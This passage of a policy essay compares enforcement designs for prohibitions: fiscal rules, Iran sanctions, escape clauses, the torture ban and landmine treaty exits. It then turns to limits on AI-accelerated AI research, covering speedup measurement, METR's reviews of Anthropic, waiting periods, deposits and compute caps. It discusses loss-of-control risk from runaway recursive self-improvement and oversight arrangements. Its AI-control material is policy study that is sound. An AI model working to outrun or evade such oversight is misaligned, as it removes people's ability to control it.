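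On September 19, only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, New York time.

Russia and China considered the procedure invalid. They argued that the three European states had skipped steps in the deal's process for settling disputes. They also argued that these states had broken the deal themselves, for example by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023, and so could not use one of its remedies. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions had expired.

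The argument about unfair conduct has some merit, since the United States abandoned the deal before Iran began to exceed its limits. But the resolution required only a notification from a participant and the absence of a contrary vote, and both conditions were met more clearly in 2025 than in 2020. The procedure worked as its designers intended until governments had to apply the sanctions. The EU restored its own sanctions within two days. But a country that considers the sanctions void will not search ships or freeze bank accounts, and the Council can't easily make Russia or China do so.

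### Where the discretion went

In each case, someone could still prevent or weaken the automatic penalty. American budget officials chose the forecast, and Congress chose which laws to count. The Commission chose whether to recommend cancelling a fine. The State Department chose not to decide, and three European governments chose when to complain. Karnofsky's report of pressure on Anthropic's threshold findings describes the same kind of problem inside a company.

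As in the earlier numerical example, an automatic penalty holds only if the enforcer would lose enough by stopping it, and the same is true of the finding that triggers it. If the finding is up to the enforcer, the enforcer loses exactly as much by making an honest one as by punishing the breach. The enforcer will therefore stop making honest findings once the gain from a breach is large enough, unless the enforcer would also lose something by making a false finding or none at all. In Egypt's case, the administration was somewhat embarrassed by avoiding the finding, and an official who made an optimistic budget forecast risked even less.

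Automatic penalties do not always push discretion into the determination, though. Officials seem to use whichever way out is easiest. European ministers refused to make a finding of a breach against France and Germany in 2003, eight years before they made fines nearly automatic. In 2016, when a fine would follow automatically, they did make that finding against Spain and Portugal. The easiest way out was then the reasoned request, which let the ministers acknowledge the breach without fining either country.

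The automatic cuts of 2013 and the Iran sanctions both took effect despite strong opposition. In each case, opponents needed the consent of someone who preferred the penalty to the alternative. Republicans preferred the cuts to a tax increase, and the Western members of the Council preferred sanctions to letting their power to restore them expire. By contrast, hardly anyone in Congress wanted the PAYGO cuts, and many European ministers could imagine needing leniency themselves one day. Making a penalty hard to cancel therefore helps only if someone whose consent is needed wants the penalty to stand.

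These four arrangements may also give too gloomy a picture, because journalists and scholars pay much more attention to automatic penalties that politicians fight over than to automatic rules that people quietly obey.

### Did the rules still change behavior?

A penalty can deter even if it is never imposed. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, writes in *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* that PAYGO has kept many bills from being considered. That is plausible, but nobody can count bills that legislators never introduced. While Gramm-Rudman-Hollings was in force, the Minneapolis Fed judged that the law's targets had constrained federal spending. Deficits fell from $221 billion in 1986 to about $153 billion in 1989, though economic growth and earlier legislation also helped.

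Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2015) studied 23 national fiscal rules in 11 EU countries and found that governments complied in only about half of all years. Even so, after a country adopted a rule, its budget figures tended to move toward the limit, so a rule can evidently influence a government that keeps breaking it.

Governments that care about deficits are more likely to adopt rules against them, so a country with a rule might have had smaller deficits anyway. Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the rules in data from 142 countries. They relied on the fact that a country is more likely to adopt a fiscal rule when its neighbors have one, whatever its own attitude to debt. Countries with rules had smaller deficits on average, but the difference disappeared after this correction. Only well-designed rules still had a measurable effect. The method works only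 if the neighbors' rules don't affect a country's budget in some other way, such as through trade.

The EU's 3 percent deficit limit changed what governments aimed for. Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that very large deficits became less common, but so did surpluses, and more countries ended up with deficits close to 3 percent. Schelling's theory of focal points would predict this, and it happened although no country had paid a fine for exceeding the limit. The limit may also have led some cautious governments to see a deficit of 2.9 percent as respectable.

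Some of the apparent improvement came only from accounting. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006) compared EU governments' reported deficits with the growth of their debts, which should roughly match. After the deficit rules came into force, governments made more use of transactions that add to debt without appearing in the deficit. In the most notorious case of misreporting, Greece raised its estimate of its 2009 deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP in October of that year.

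American states offer a better test of enforcement because nearly all have some kind of balanced-budget rule, but the rules differ in strength. James Poterba (1994) found that for every $100 of unexpected deficit, states with strict rules cut spending by about $44 within the same year, compared with $17 in states with weak rules.

Henning Bohn and Robert Inman (1996) used data from 47 states to study which features of the rules mattered. Rules that required only a balanced plan at the start of the year had little effect, since a governor could satisfy them with an optimistic forecast, as Congress had done under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. Rules that required the accounts to balance at the end of the year did reduce deficits. They worked better when they were in the state's constitution, where legislators could not easily change them, and when voters elected the state's supreme court, so that judges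 did not owe their jobs to the politicians they were judging. States did not adopt these features at random, and those with strict rules may simply have had more cautious voters. But Gramm-Rudman-Hollings lacked all three of the features that went with smaller deficits.

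## Exceptions, false alarms and the power to amend

Budget rules in American states worked better when legislators could not easily change them. But if keeping a rule becomes unbearable in a crisis, the people bound by it may abandon it altogether. Some economists therefore argue that a rule lasts longer with an exception, as long as using it has a serious downside for them.

### An exception with a price

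Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) starts from the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described. A government tempted to create inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People then expect less inflation, but the banker does too little to help in a recession. Lohmann proposes letting the government dismiss the banker, but with a penalty to itself. In a mild recession, dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can ignore the government. In a very severe one it would be, so the banker gives way to avoid dismissal.

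Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, apply similar reasoning to trade agreements, which nearly always include an escape clause. Governments that sign one can't predict how hard their own industries will later press them for protection. Suppose a government would gain 20 by breaking the agreement in a normal year and 150 in a crisis, and that continued cooperation is worth 100 to it. Without an escape clause, it keeps the agreement until the first crisis and then abandons it. With one, the result depends on the price of using it:

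| Price of the exception | Normal year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Uses the exception | Uses the exception |
| 60 | Keeps the rule | Pays, then returns to the rule |
| 120 | Keeps the rule | Abandons the agreement |

Only a price between 20 and 100 for using the exception preserves the agreement through a crisis without inviting constant use. At 10, the rule hardly restrains anyone, and at 120, leaving the agreement is cheaper than paying.

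An exception can require compensation without an international authority to collect it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt, usually by lowering another tariff, or accept equivalent retaliation. It complied because its partners would otherwise stop cooperating. The institution only had to check that it had complied and tell the other countries.

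Rosendorff and Milner did not test the theory systematically, but the trade record is loosely consistent with it. American industries and officials brought 92 cases under the national escape clause between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won protection. Antidumping duties, which usually burden a government less, have been used far more often, more than 2,000 times worldwide since 1970. The two counts cover different places and periods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

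Many exceptions outside trade are too easy to use by this standard. The EU reduced Spain's and Portugal's fines to zero in return for little more than new promises, and Anthropic's 2024 escape clause would have required mainly a public acknowledgment and some lobbying.

Other parties also need to know whether the emergency is real. Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (2004) considers governments that know how much pressure they face at home when their partners do not. If a government must give up a lot to use an exception, it has less reason to pretend it has an emergency. Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* relies instead on audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer when people see them break a commitment, which arise only if somebody is watching and objects.

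The main objection to an exception is that it makes its own use more likely. Suppose a government fixes its exchange rate but reserves the right to devalue in a crisis. If workers and firms expect a devaluation, they raise wages and prices in advance. Exports become too expensive, unemployment rises, and the government devalues in a crisis that its escape clause helped to cause and that it might otherwise have avoided.

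The theory also depends on everyone being able to recover from a temporary breach. Trading partners can put up with a tariff for a year because they can sell their goods again when it ends. But if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model during an emergency, it can't get them back afterwards, however much it pays. Escape clauses are therefore much harder to justify for prohibitions on irreversible acts.

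### Torture and the ticking bomb

The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even in war. Philosophers have tested this position by imagining an emergency in which torturing a captured terrorist would reveal where a bomb is hidden. Jeremy Bentham described a harder case for anyone who thinks torture uniquely evil, in which torturing one criminal would save a hundred innocent people from torture.

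After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the law professor Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges issue warrants for nonlethal torture when the torture might immediately save lives. He expected officials to torture in such an emergency anyway and thought a warrant would at least make them accountable for it.

The strongest objection is that nobody could confine torture to real emergencies. According to *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, officials would have to know that the bomb will go off, that there is no other way to stop it, that they have the right person, that he helped plant it, and that torture will get reliable information from him. An official who was 90 percent sure of each, with independent chances of error, would be right about all five only 59 percent of the time. The greatest danger, according to the essay, is that torture would spread through the institutions that were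 allowed to use it.

Supporters of threshold deontology, a more cautious view, hold that torture is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, but permissible when the stakes are extreme enough. This avoids having to let a city die to spare one guilty person. But the threshold is hard to justify. If it is 1,000 lives, an official may not torture to save 999 people but may do so to save 1,000, even though saving the one additional person could never justify torture by itself. Officials would also have a strong incentive to estimate that 1,100 people were in danger when the evidence suggested 900.

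In *Torture and Positive Law*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004) defends the absolute ban on torture. He calls it a legal archetype, a rule that represents a larger commitment "to break the link between law and brutality". Many other rules, such as those protecting prisoners and suspects, express the same commitment. If judges could authorize torture, it would be harder to explain why police may not beat a suspect. On this view, an exception does damage well beyond the cases it covers.

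Waldron was responding partly to a 2002 memorandum signed by Jay Bybee, then a senior Justice Department lawyer. Bybee argued that only the most extreme pain, comparable to that of organ failure or death, counted as torture. Under that definition, the government could claim to respect the ban while permitting much of what most people thought it forbade. The government repudiated the memorandum after it became public in 2004. The ban's absolute wording had not prevented the abuse, and may have encouraged lawyers to narrow the definition of torture because they could not claim an exception.

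Unusually for a defender of absolute rules, Waldron thinks there is something wrong with demanding a precise definition of torture, because interrogators may want one as "something to work around, something to game". A speed limit needs an exact number because people have good reasons to drive nearly that fast. Interrogators have no comparable reason to come close to torture, so a vague boundary that keeps them well away from it may be useful. However, a vague rule is harder to enforce automatically because someone has to judge each borderline case.

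Bentham's case is the most serious difficulty for Waldron. *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (Opinio Juris, 2011) reports that Waldron admits how hard it is to explain keeping an absolute rule "even when so much of value is stacked on the other side". Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, argues that Waldron's reasons either depend on religious belief or support only rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow whichever rules have the best results overall. A rule utilitarian could accept that torture might be right in some imaginable case and still want the law always to forbid it.

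Mendus's objection weakens the legal ban less than the moral one. Lawmakers can adopt an absolute rule because officials will misjudge emergencies, as Schauer argued about rules in general. Israel's Supreme Court took a middle position in 1999, ruling that the government could not authorize harsh interrogation methods in advance, but that an interrogator who used them in a real emergency might plead necessity if prosecuted. This resembles Schauer's proposal to leave justified breaches unpunished, and it works only if someone is willing to prosecute unjustified ones. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which brought the case, has long objected that complaints against interrogators almost never lead to charges.

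### When most alarms are false

Automatic penalties also depend on somebody recognizing a real danger. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new AI models are dangerous, and that a test catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.9 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones (5 percent of 98). About 72 percent of automatic stops will be mistakes, even though the test classifies 95 percent of models correctly.

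The share of mistaken stops depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20 in every 100 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 19 of them and 4 safe ones, so only 17 percent of the stops would be mistaken. A trigger can therefore seem unreliable for years, then be right much more often once dangerous models become common and it is needed most. By then, legislators or executives may have abolished it because of the earlier false alarms.

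One solution is to begin with a short pause and examine the model more thoroughly before imposing a longer halt. Compare three ways of responding to the flagged models in the original example:

- **Immediate halt:** the developer stops work on the model for a year.
- **Balanced examination:** the developer pauses for a month while outsiders examine the model. Their examination again catches 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly condemns 5 percent of safe ones. A condemned model stays halted for the rest of the year.
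- **Cautious examination:** the procedure is the same, but the examiners give less benefit of the doubt. They catch 99 percent of dangerous models and wrongly condemn 20 percent of safe ones.

| Result per 100 models | Immediate halt | Balanced examination | Cautious examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models halted for a year | 4.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total months lost on safe models | 59 | 8 | 16 |
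| Dangerous models that get through | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The balanced examination avoids about 51 months of needless delay but lets nearly twice as many dangerous models through, because it adds a second point at which they can be missed. It is worth using only if releasing a dangerous model does less harm than delaying safe ones by a total of about 540 months. The threshold for the cautious examination is about 2,300 months. Examiners should therefore accept many false alarms if a release could be catastrophic.

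These figures depend on the examination making different mistakes from the first test. If both rely on the same biology quiz, the examination will mostly repeat the first test's errors. The pause also has to come before release, while the developer can still keep the model from the public.

A bright-line prohibition can remain a rule, rather than become a standard, when it is enforced by a pause followed by an examination. Lawmakers weigh the drawbacks once, when they choose the tests and the length of the pause, and the examiners decide only whether the model is dangerous. A one-month pause is also easier to impose honestly than a year-long one, because the people making the first finding know that a mistake won't be ruinous.

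### Making a ban hard to change

There are several ways to make a prohibition harder to repeal, and each works against a different kind of pressure.

A notice period makes a party wait after it decides to leave an agreement before it is free to act. The United States, for example, had to give six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The wait gives other parties time to object or prepare, and it means that leaving gains a party nothing if the temptation passes before the period ends. A notice period is much less useful against pressure that lasts for years.

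A supermajority requirement lets a minority preserve a rule, whether the rule is good or bad. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so any thirteen can block one.

Finally, a rule can bar its members from leaving during a crisis, when they are most tempted to. This gives them a reason to leave before the crisis begins.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

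Members of the 1997 Ottawa Treaty agree "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The treaty permits no reservations, so a country cannot exempt itself from part of it when joining. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, but Russia, China and the United States never joined.

However, Article 20 lets a member withdraw if it explains its reasons and gives six months' notice. If the member is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict is over.

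In 2025, five countries bordering Russia used this right. Their explanations appear in notices circulated by the United Nations, titled *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Lithuania* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025):

| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty | A main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 | It needed as much military flexibility as possible against a threat to its existence |
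| Latvia | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 | Nothing else could replace what mines add to its defenses |
| Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion and put psychological pressure on enemy troops |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 | It had to be ready for long, large-scale warfare |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 | Hostile states could exploit its legal and moral restraint |

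Lithuania added that membership had not protected Ukraine, where Russia has used mines extensively. These reasons fit the argument that a prohibition weakens as the gain from breaking it grows. But the five governments followed the exit procedure rather than breaking the ban, so even an automatic penalty for violations would not have applied to them.

The notice rule did delay some preparations. Lithuania's defense ministry said it would wait until the withdrawal took effect before starting official talks on buying or producing mines, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). When Poland left, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said it aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. But Russia was still a threat six months later, and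 none of the five countries reversed its decision.

A supermajority requirement would probably not have stopped Lithuania or Finland from leaving the treaty either. Lithuania's parliament approved withdrawal by 107 votes to none, and Finland's by 157 to 18. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the Russian threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called it "remarkably bad faith" to leave the treaty just as conflict became a real possibility, according to Mines Action Canada (2025). Her point is that the treaty exists to limit what states do in war. But the rule against leaving during a conflict may have encouraged the five states to leave while still at peace, because waiting for an invasion would have been too late.

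Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty. On July 18, 2025, it told the UN that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). Its suspension law cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The government had introduced, passed and signed that law within days and without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Human Rights Watch argues in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict.

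The other members rejected the suspension at a meeting in Geneva that December. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) states that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The members imposed no penalty and invited Ukraine to continue a cooperative dialogue. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Ukraine did not attend.

Rosendorff and Milner's theory suggests that a costly escape clause might have kept some of these countries in the treaty. For example, it might have let a member under invasion lay mines on its own territory if it mapped every minefield and paid in advance to clear them. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* (2025) warned that accepting Ukraine's suspension would have opened a "back door" in wartime, when civilians need protection most. The same objection applies to a formal escape clause. A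 wartime exception would remove most of a landmine ban's value because the ban matters mainly in war, whereas a trade agreement is useful mostly in normal years and keeps most of its value with an exception for crises.

The landmine ban treaty has survived so far. It had 162 members in November 2026, after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). But exits may spread to other bans. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025, and Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reported that Tusk was considering the same step for Poland.

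## Enforcement designs for AI prohibitions

Five countries could leave the landmine treaty because the governments that wrote it kept the power to leave. Legislators who write a new prohibition also decide who will have each power over it. Their options are easier to compare when applied to the same rule. Suppose no developer may let AI speed up AI research to more than twice its normal pace until the developer has proven that its safeguards work.

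Leading AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this had made AI advance "drastically faster" since about that summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. According to Noahpinion, the biggest question in the debate about slowing AI down is whether to curb this process.

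### Measuring the pace of research

The rule limits a ratio:

speedup = yearly progress with AI's help / yearly progress without it

Nobody can observe the second quantity, because no leading developer still works without AI. An evaluator can use the company's earlier pace instead, but then has to work out how much of any change came from AI rather than from extra staff or computing power.

METR attempted this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They compared how quickly Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had grown before and after October 2025:

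| Method | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

A limit of 2 falls within both ranges, so even evaluators inside the company could not say with confidence whether the company had exceeded it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble more complex work.

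The answer also depends on whether the law limits the total pace or only AI's contribution to it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the company would have reached 1.18 without it. AI's contribution is then a speedup of about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18), well below the limit. A law that limited the total pace would be easier to apply, but it would penalize a company for hiring more researchers.

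Asking employees how much faster they work is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed it.

Measurements also arrive late, because faster progress appears in benchmark scores only after researchers have done the work that produced it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic described this problem in filings made before it sold shares to the public. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If a company in breach is progressing at twice the normal pace and the breach takes six months to detect, it will have made a year of normal progress by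 then.

### How Anthropic decided that it had crossed its own line

Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold much like the one in this example, and the company's finding changed considerably within three months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

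METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

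Counting expected acceleration gives an earlier warning, which partly solves the problem of late measurements. But it relies on forecasts that outsiders have not seen instead of data that an evaluator can check. Anthropic also announced the finding without having to stop anything, so it faced little of the pressure that Karnofsky described.

The measurements may also become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

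OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Perplexity takes little computation, and its trend could indicate how quickly models are improving. However, the score depends on which text the evaluators use, and it doesn't measure whether people can control the model.

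### A waiting period instead of a speed

Lawmakers could avoid much of the measurement by regulating what developers do with a new model. Amodei has proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. The company therefore loses only the difference between the two:

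days lost = length of wait × (1 − pace with old model / pace with new model)

Suppose the old model lets researchers work at 1.6 times the normal pace and the new one at 2 times. Waiting 14 days to use the new model then sets the company back by 2.8 days, and waiting 90 days sets it back by 18. If the new model instead made research four times as fast as the old one, the 14-day wait would set the company back by 10.5 days. A fixed waiting period therefore delays research only a little when each model helps slightly more than the last, but delays it much more when there is a risk of runaway progress, which Amodei wants to prevent.

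An evaluator could check compliance by examining records of which model did which work. Someone would still have to decide when a company has finished training a model and which research is "aimed at" improving the next one. A company might also use an unfinished version of the model before the wait begins. These problems are much narrower than estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

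### Seven designs for one rule

The table applies seven designs to the limit on research speed:

| Design | Who observes | Who determines | What follows without another decision | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer, which has to submit evidence | A regulator | The faster research stays forbidden | The regulator, by approving it |
| Suspension after a finding | Evaluators inside the company | An independent body | The developer has to stop using the model | The same body, or a court |
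| Deposit | Evaluators inside the company | An independent body | The developer loses the money | A court, or anyone with power over the body holding the money |
| Fine scaled to revenue | The regulator's investigators | The regulator, subject to appeal | Nothing | The regulator, by not pursuing the case |
| Private lawsuit | Employees, customers or competitors | A court | A minimum payment, if the law sets one | The plaintiff, by settling |
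| Reciprocal commitment | Competitors | Each company for itself | The other companies are free to speed up | The other companies, by keeping to the limit anyway |
| Limit on computing power | Meters in chips or data centers | Whoever set the allowance | The computers refuse further work | Whoever can raise the allowance |

Under **prior approval**, delay hurts the regulated party, as it did under the Voting Rights Act, because a developer cannot proceed until the regulator agrees. This suits activities with a clear start, such as training runs. A limit on research speed is harder to enforce this way, because a company may pass it months after approval just by using the same model more. Lawmakers could make each approval expire after, say, six months, so that the developer has to return with new evidence. The main danger is that the regulator approves everything, either because it has too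 few experts to question applications or because politicians are impatient for the model.

**A suspension that follows an independent finding** lets research begin without permission, so it burdens careful developers less. It should cover internal use as well as public release, because the danger in this example comes from what the company does with the model internally, and a developer forbidden to sell a model could devote more of its computers to research. But suspending internal use would be a much heavier consequence, and evaluators might hesitate to make a finding that stops a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars based on an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. A short initial pause would reduce this pressure, for the same reasons that it helps with false alarms.

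With **a deposit**, each developer hands over a large sum in advance and loses it if an independent body finds a breach, like the bet in Schelling's example of the house buyer. The government then doesn't have to collect the money from a company that is bankrupt or willing to spend years in court. This works only if the developer has given up control of the money. Since 1977, US law has similarly required coal companies to post a bond for restoring land before they can mine it. Some states accepted a large company's own promise to pay instead of a bond from someone else, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

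The deposit also has to be large. If evaluators detect 80 percent of breaches, a $10 billion deposit deters only breaches worth less than $8 billion to the developer. Deterring a breach worth $50 billion takes a deposit of $62.5 billion. Leading developers might be able to afford this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. But a deposit that large would shut out smaller competitors unless the required amount rose with a developer's size.

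Lawmakers also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. A regulator that kept the money would profit from finding breaches, and competitors that shared it would have a reason to make false accusations. Paying it into a fund that neither the regulator nor the competitors control would avoid both problems. The law could also require the deposit to be returned in quarterly installments, each released only after the evaluators certify that the developer has complied. The developer would then not get its money back if the evaluators did nothing, whereas under an ordinary penalty it keeps its money unless someone acts against it.

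**Fines scaled to revenue** are harder to treat as a routine expense than a fixed maximum like the one in SB 53. But last year's revenue may be a poor measure of what a breach is worth, because a company speeds up research for the sake of future models. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay at most $3.5 billion under a 7 percent limit, even if the breach gained it a lead worth many times more. Charging a percentage for each week that research exceeds the permitted speed would at least make the fine grow as the breach continues, but the regulator would still have to choose to bring the case.

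**Private lawsuits** reduce dependence on one regulator, but they are poorly suited to enforcing limits on research speed. A person whose data a company leaks can show an injury, but it is hard to show one from a company's research going 2.3 times as fast as normal, and outsiders would rarely know that it had. The law would have to let people sue without showing an injury and give them access to the evaluators' findings. It could also reward employees who report a breach, just as the US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Even then, the company could pay a plaintiff to settle, much as Schelling's seller could pay someone to cancel the buyer's bet.

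**Reciprocal commitments** bind each company only while its competitors keep theirs. The threat to retaliate is easy to believe because a company that answers a breach by speeding up its own research does what it was already tempted to do, whereas a government that imposes sanctions loses trade. The same temptation is likely to make companies too eager to find a breach. If each of five developers has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its promise for a year, the chance that all five will is only 59 percent, and one failure, or perhaps just the suspicion of one, can release everyone. A shared evaluator could confirm breaches before anyone responds, and companies could agree to match a competitor's excess instead of abandoning the limit entirely.

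Limits on computing power come closest to automatic enforcement. A data center or chip could block further work once a developer had used its monthly allowance for research on new capabilities. But the same computers also run safety research and answer customers' questions, so somebody has to check what each job is for. The allowance would also have to shrink as algorithms improved, which would happen sooner if AI research sped up.

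### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

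He followed this on November 30 with principles for legislation. They would apply to models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the main provisions:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks.
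- Embedded evaluators would work inside companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- A waiting period would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI.
- A qualified agency could block a model that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

Parekh thinks the power to stop a training run comes close to requiring a license to train. That depends on whether a developer must wait for the agency's permission or may start unless the agency objects. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That process would protect developers from an unfair ban, but they could also use it to delay a justified one.

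In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer instead of only slowing it down. That is an advantage, but thresholds bring back discretion, because an agency has to judge how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, whereas it can measure computing power directly.

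### What the companies have done themselves

Anthropic waits 14 days, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He says the company may lengthen its wait. Using the figures above, his recommendation would set a company back by 12 to 18 days per model, compared with about 3 under the 14-day wait. The gap gives a rough idea of how much further he thinks companies could go if a law also bound their competitors.

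Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

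The slowdown goes further than Anthropic's investors might have expected. Mowshowitz had read the company's October filing as ruling out most unilateral slowing beyond embedded evaluators, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its competitors without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic slowed down a month later, but it still decides how long to wait, whether its progress is satisfactory and when to change the policy.

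The embedded evaluators are the most important change because they give someone outside the company access to internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of this arrangement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

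Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and it would defeat the purpose of a speed limit. In banking, such evidence usually goes to a public authority instead of the public. If evaluators sent an unredacted report to an agency, the agency could act on the details without giving them to competitors. At present, METR can publicly report a problem, but nobody has to respond.

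OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It asks companies to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

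OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, which is the most valuable feature of prior approval. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, points out that OpenAI leaves open where the first threshold lies, what evidence would be enough and who would review it. Parekh adds that OpenAI mentions no role for government and no enforcement. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is too harsh for an outline that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents as a starting point. Still, if each company reviews its own evidence, the requirement will differ little from an ordinary safety framework.

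### The Accord and the standards body

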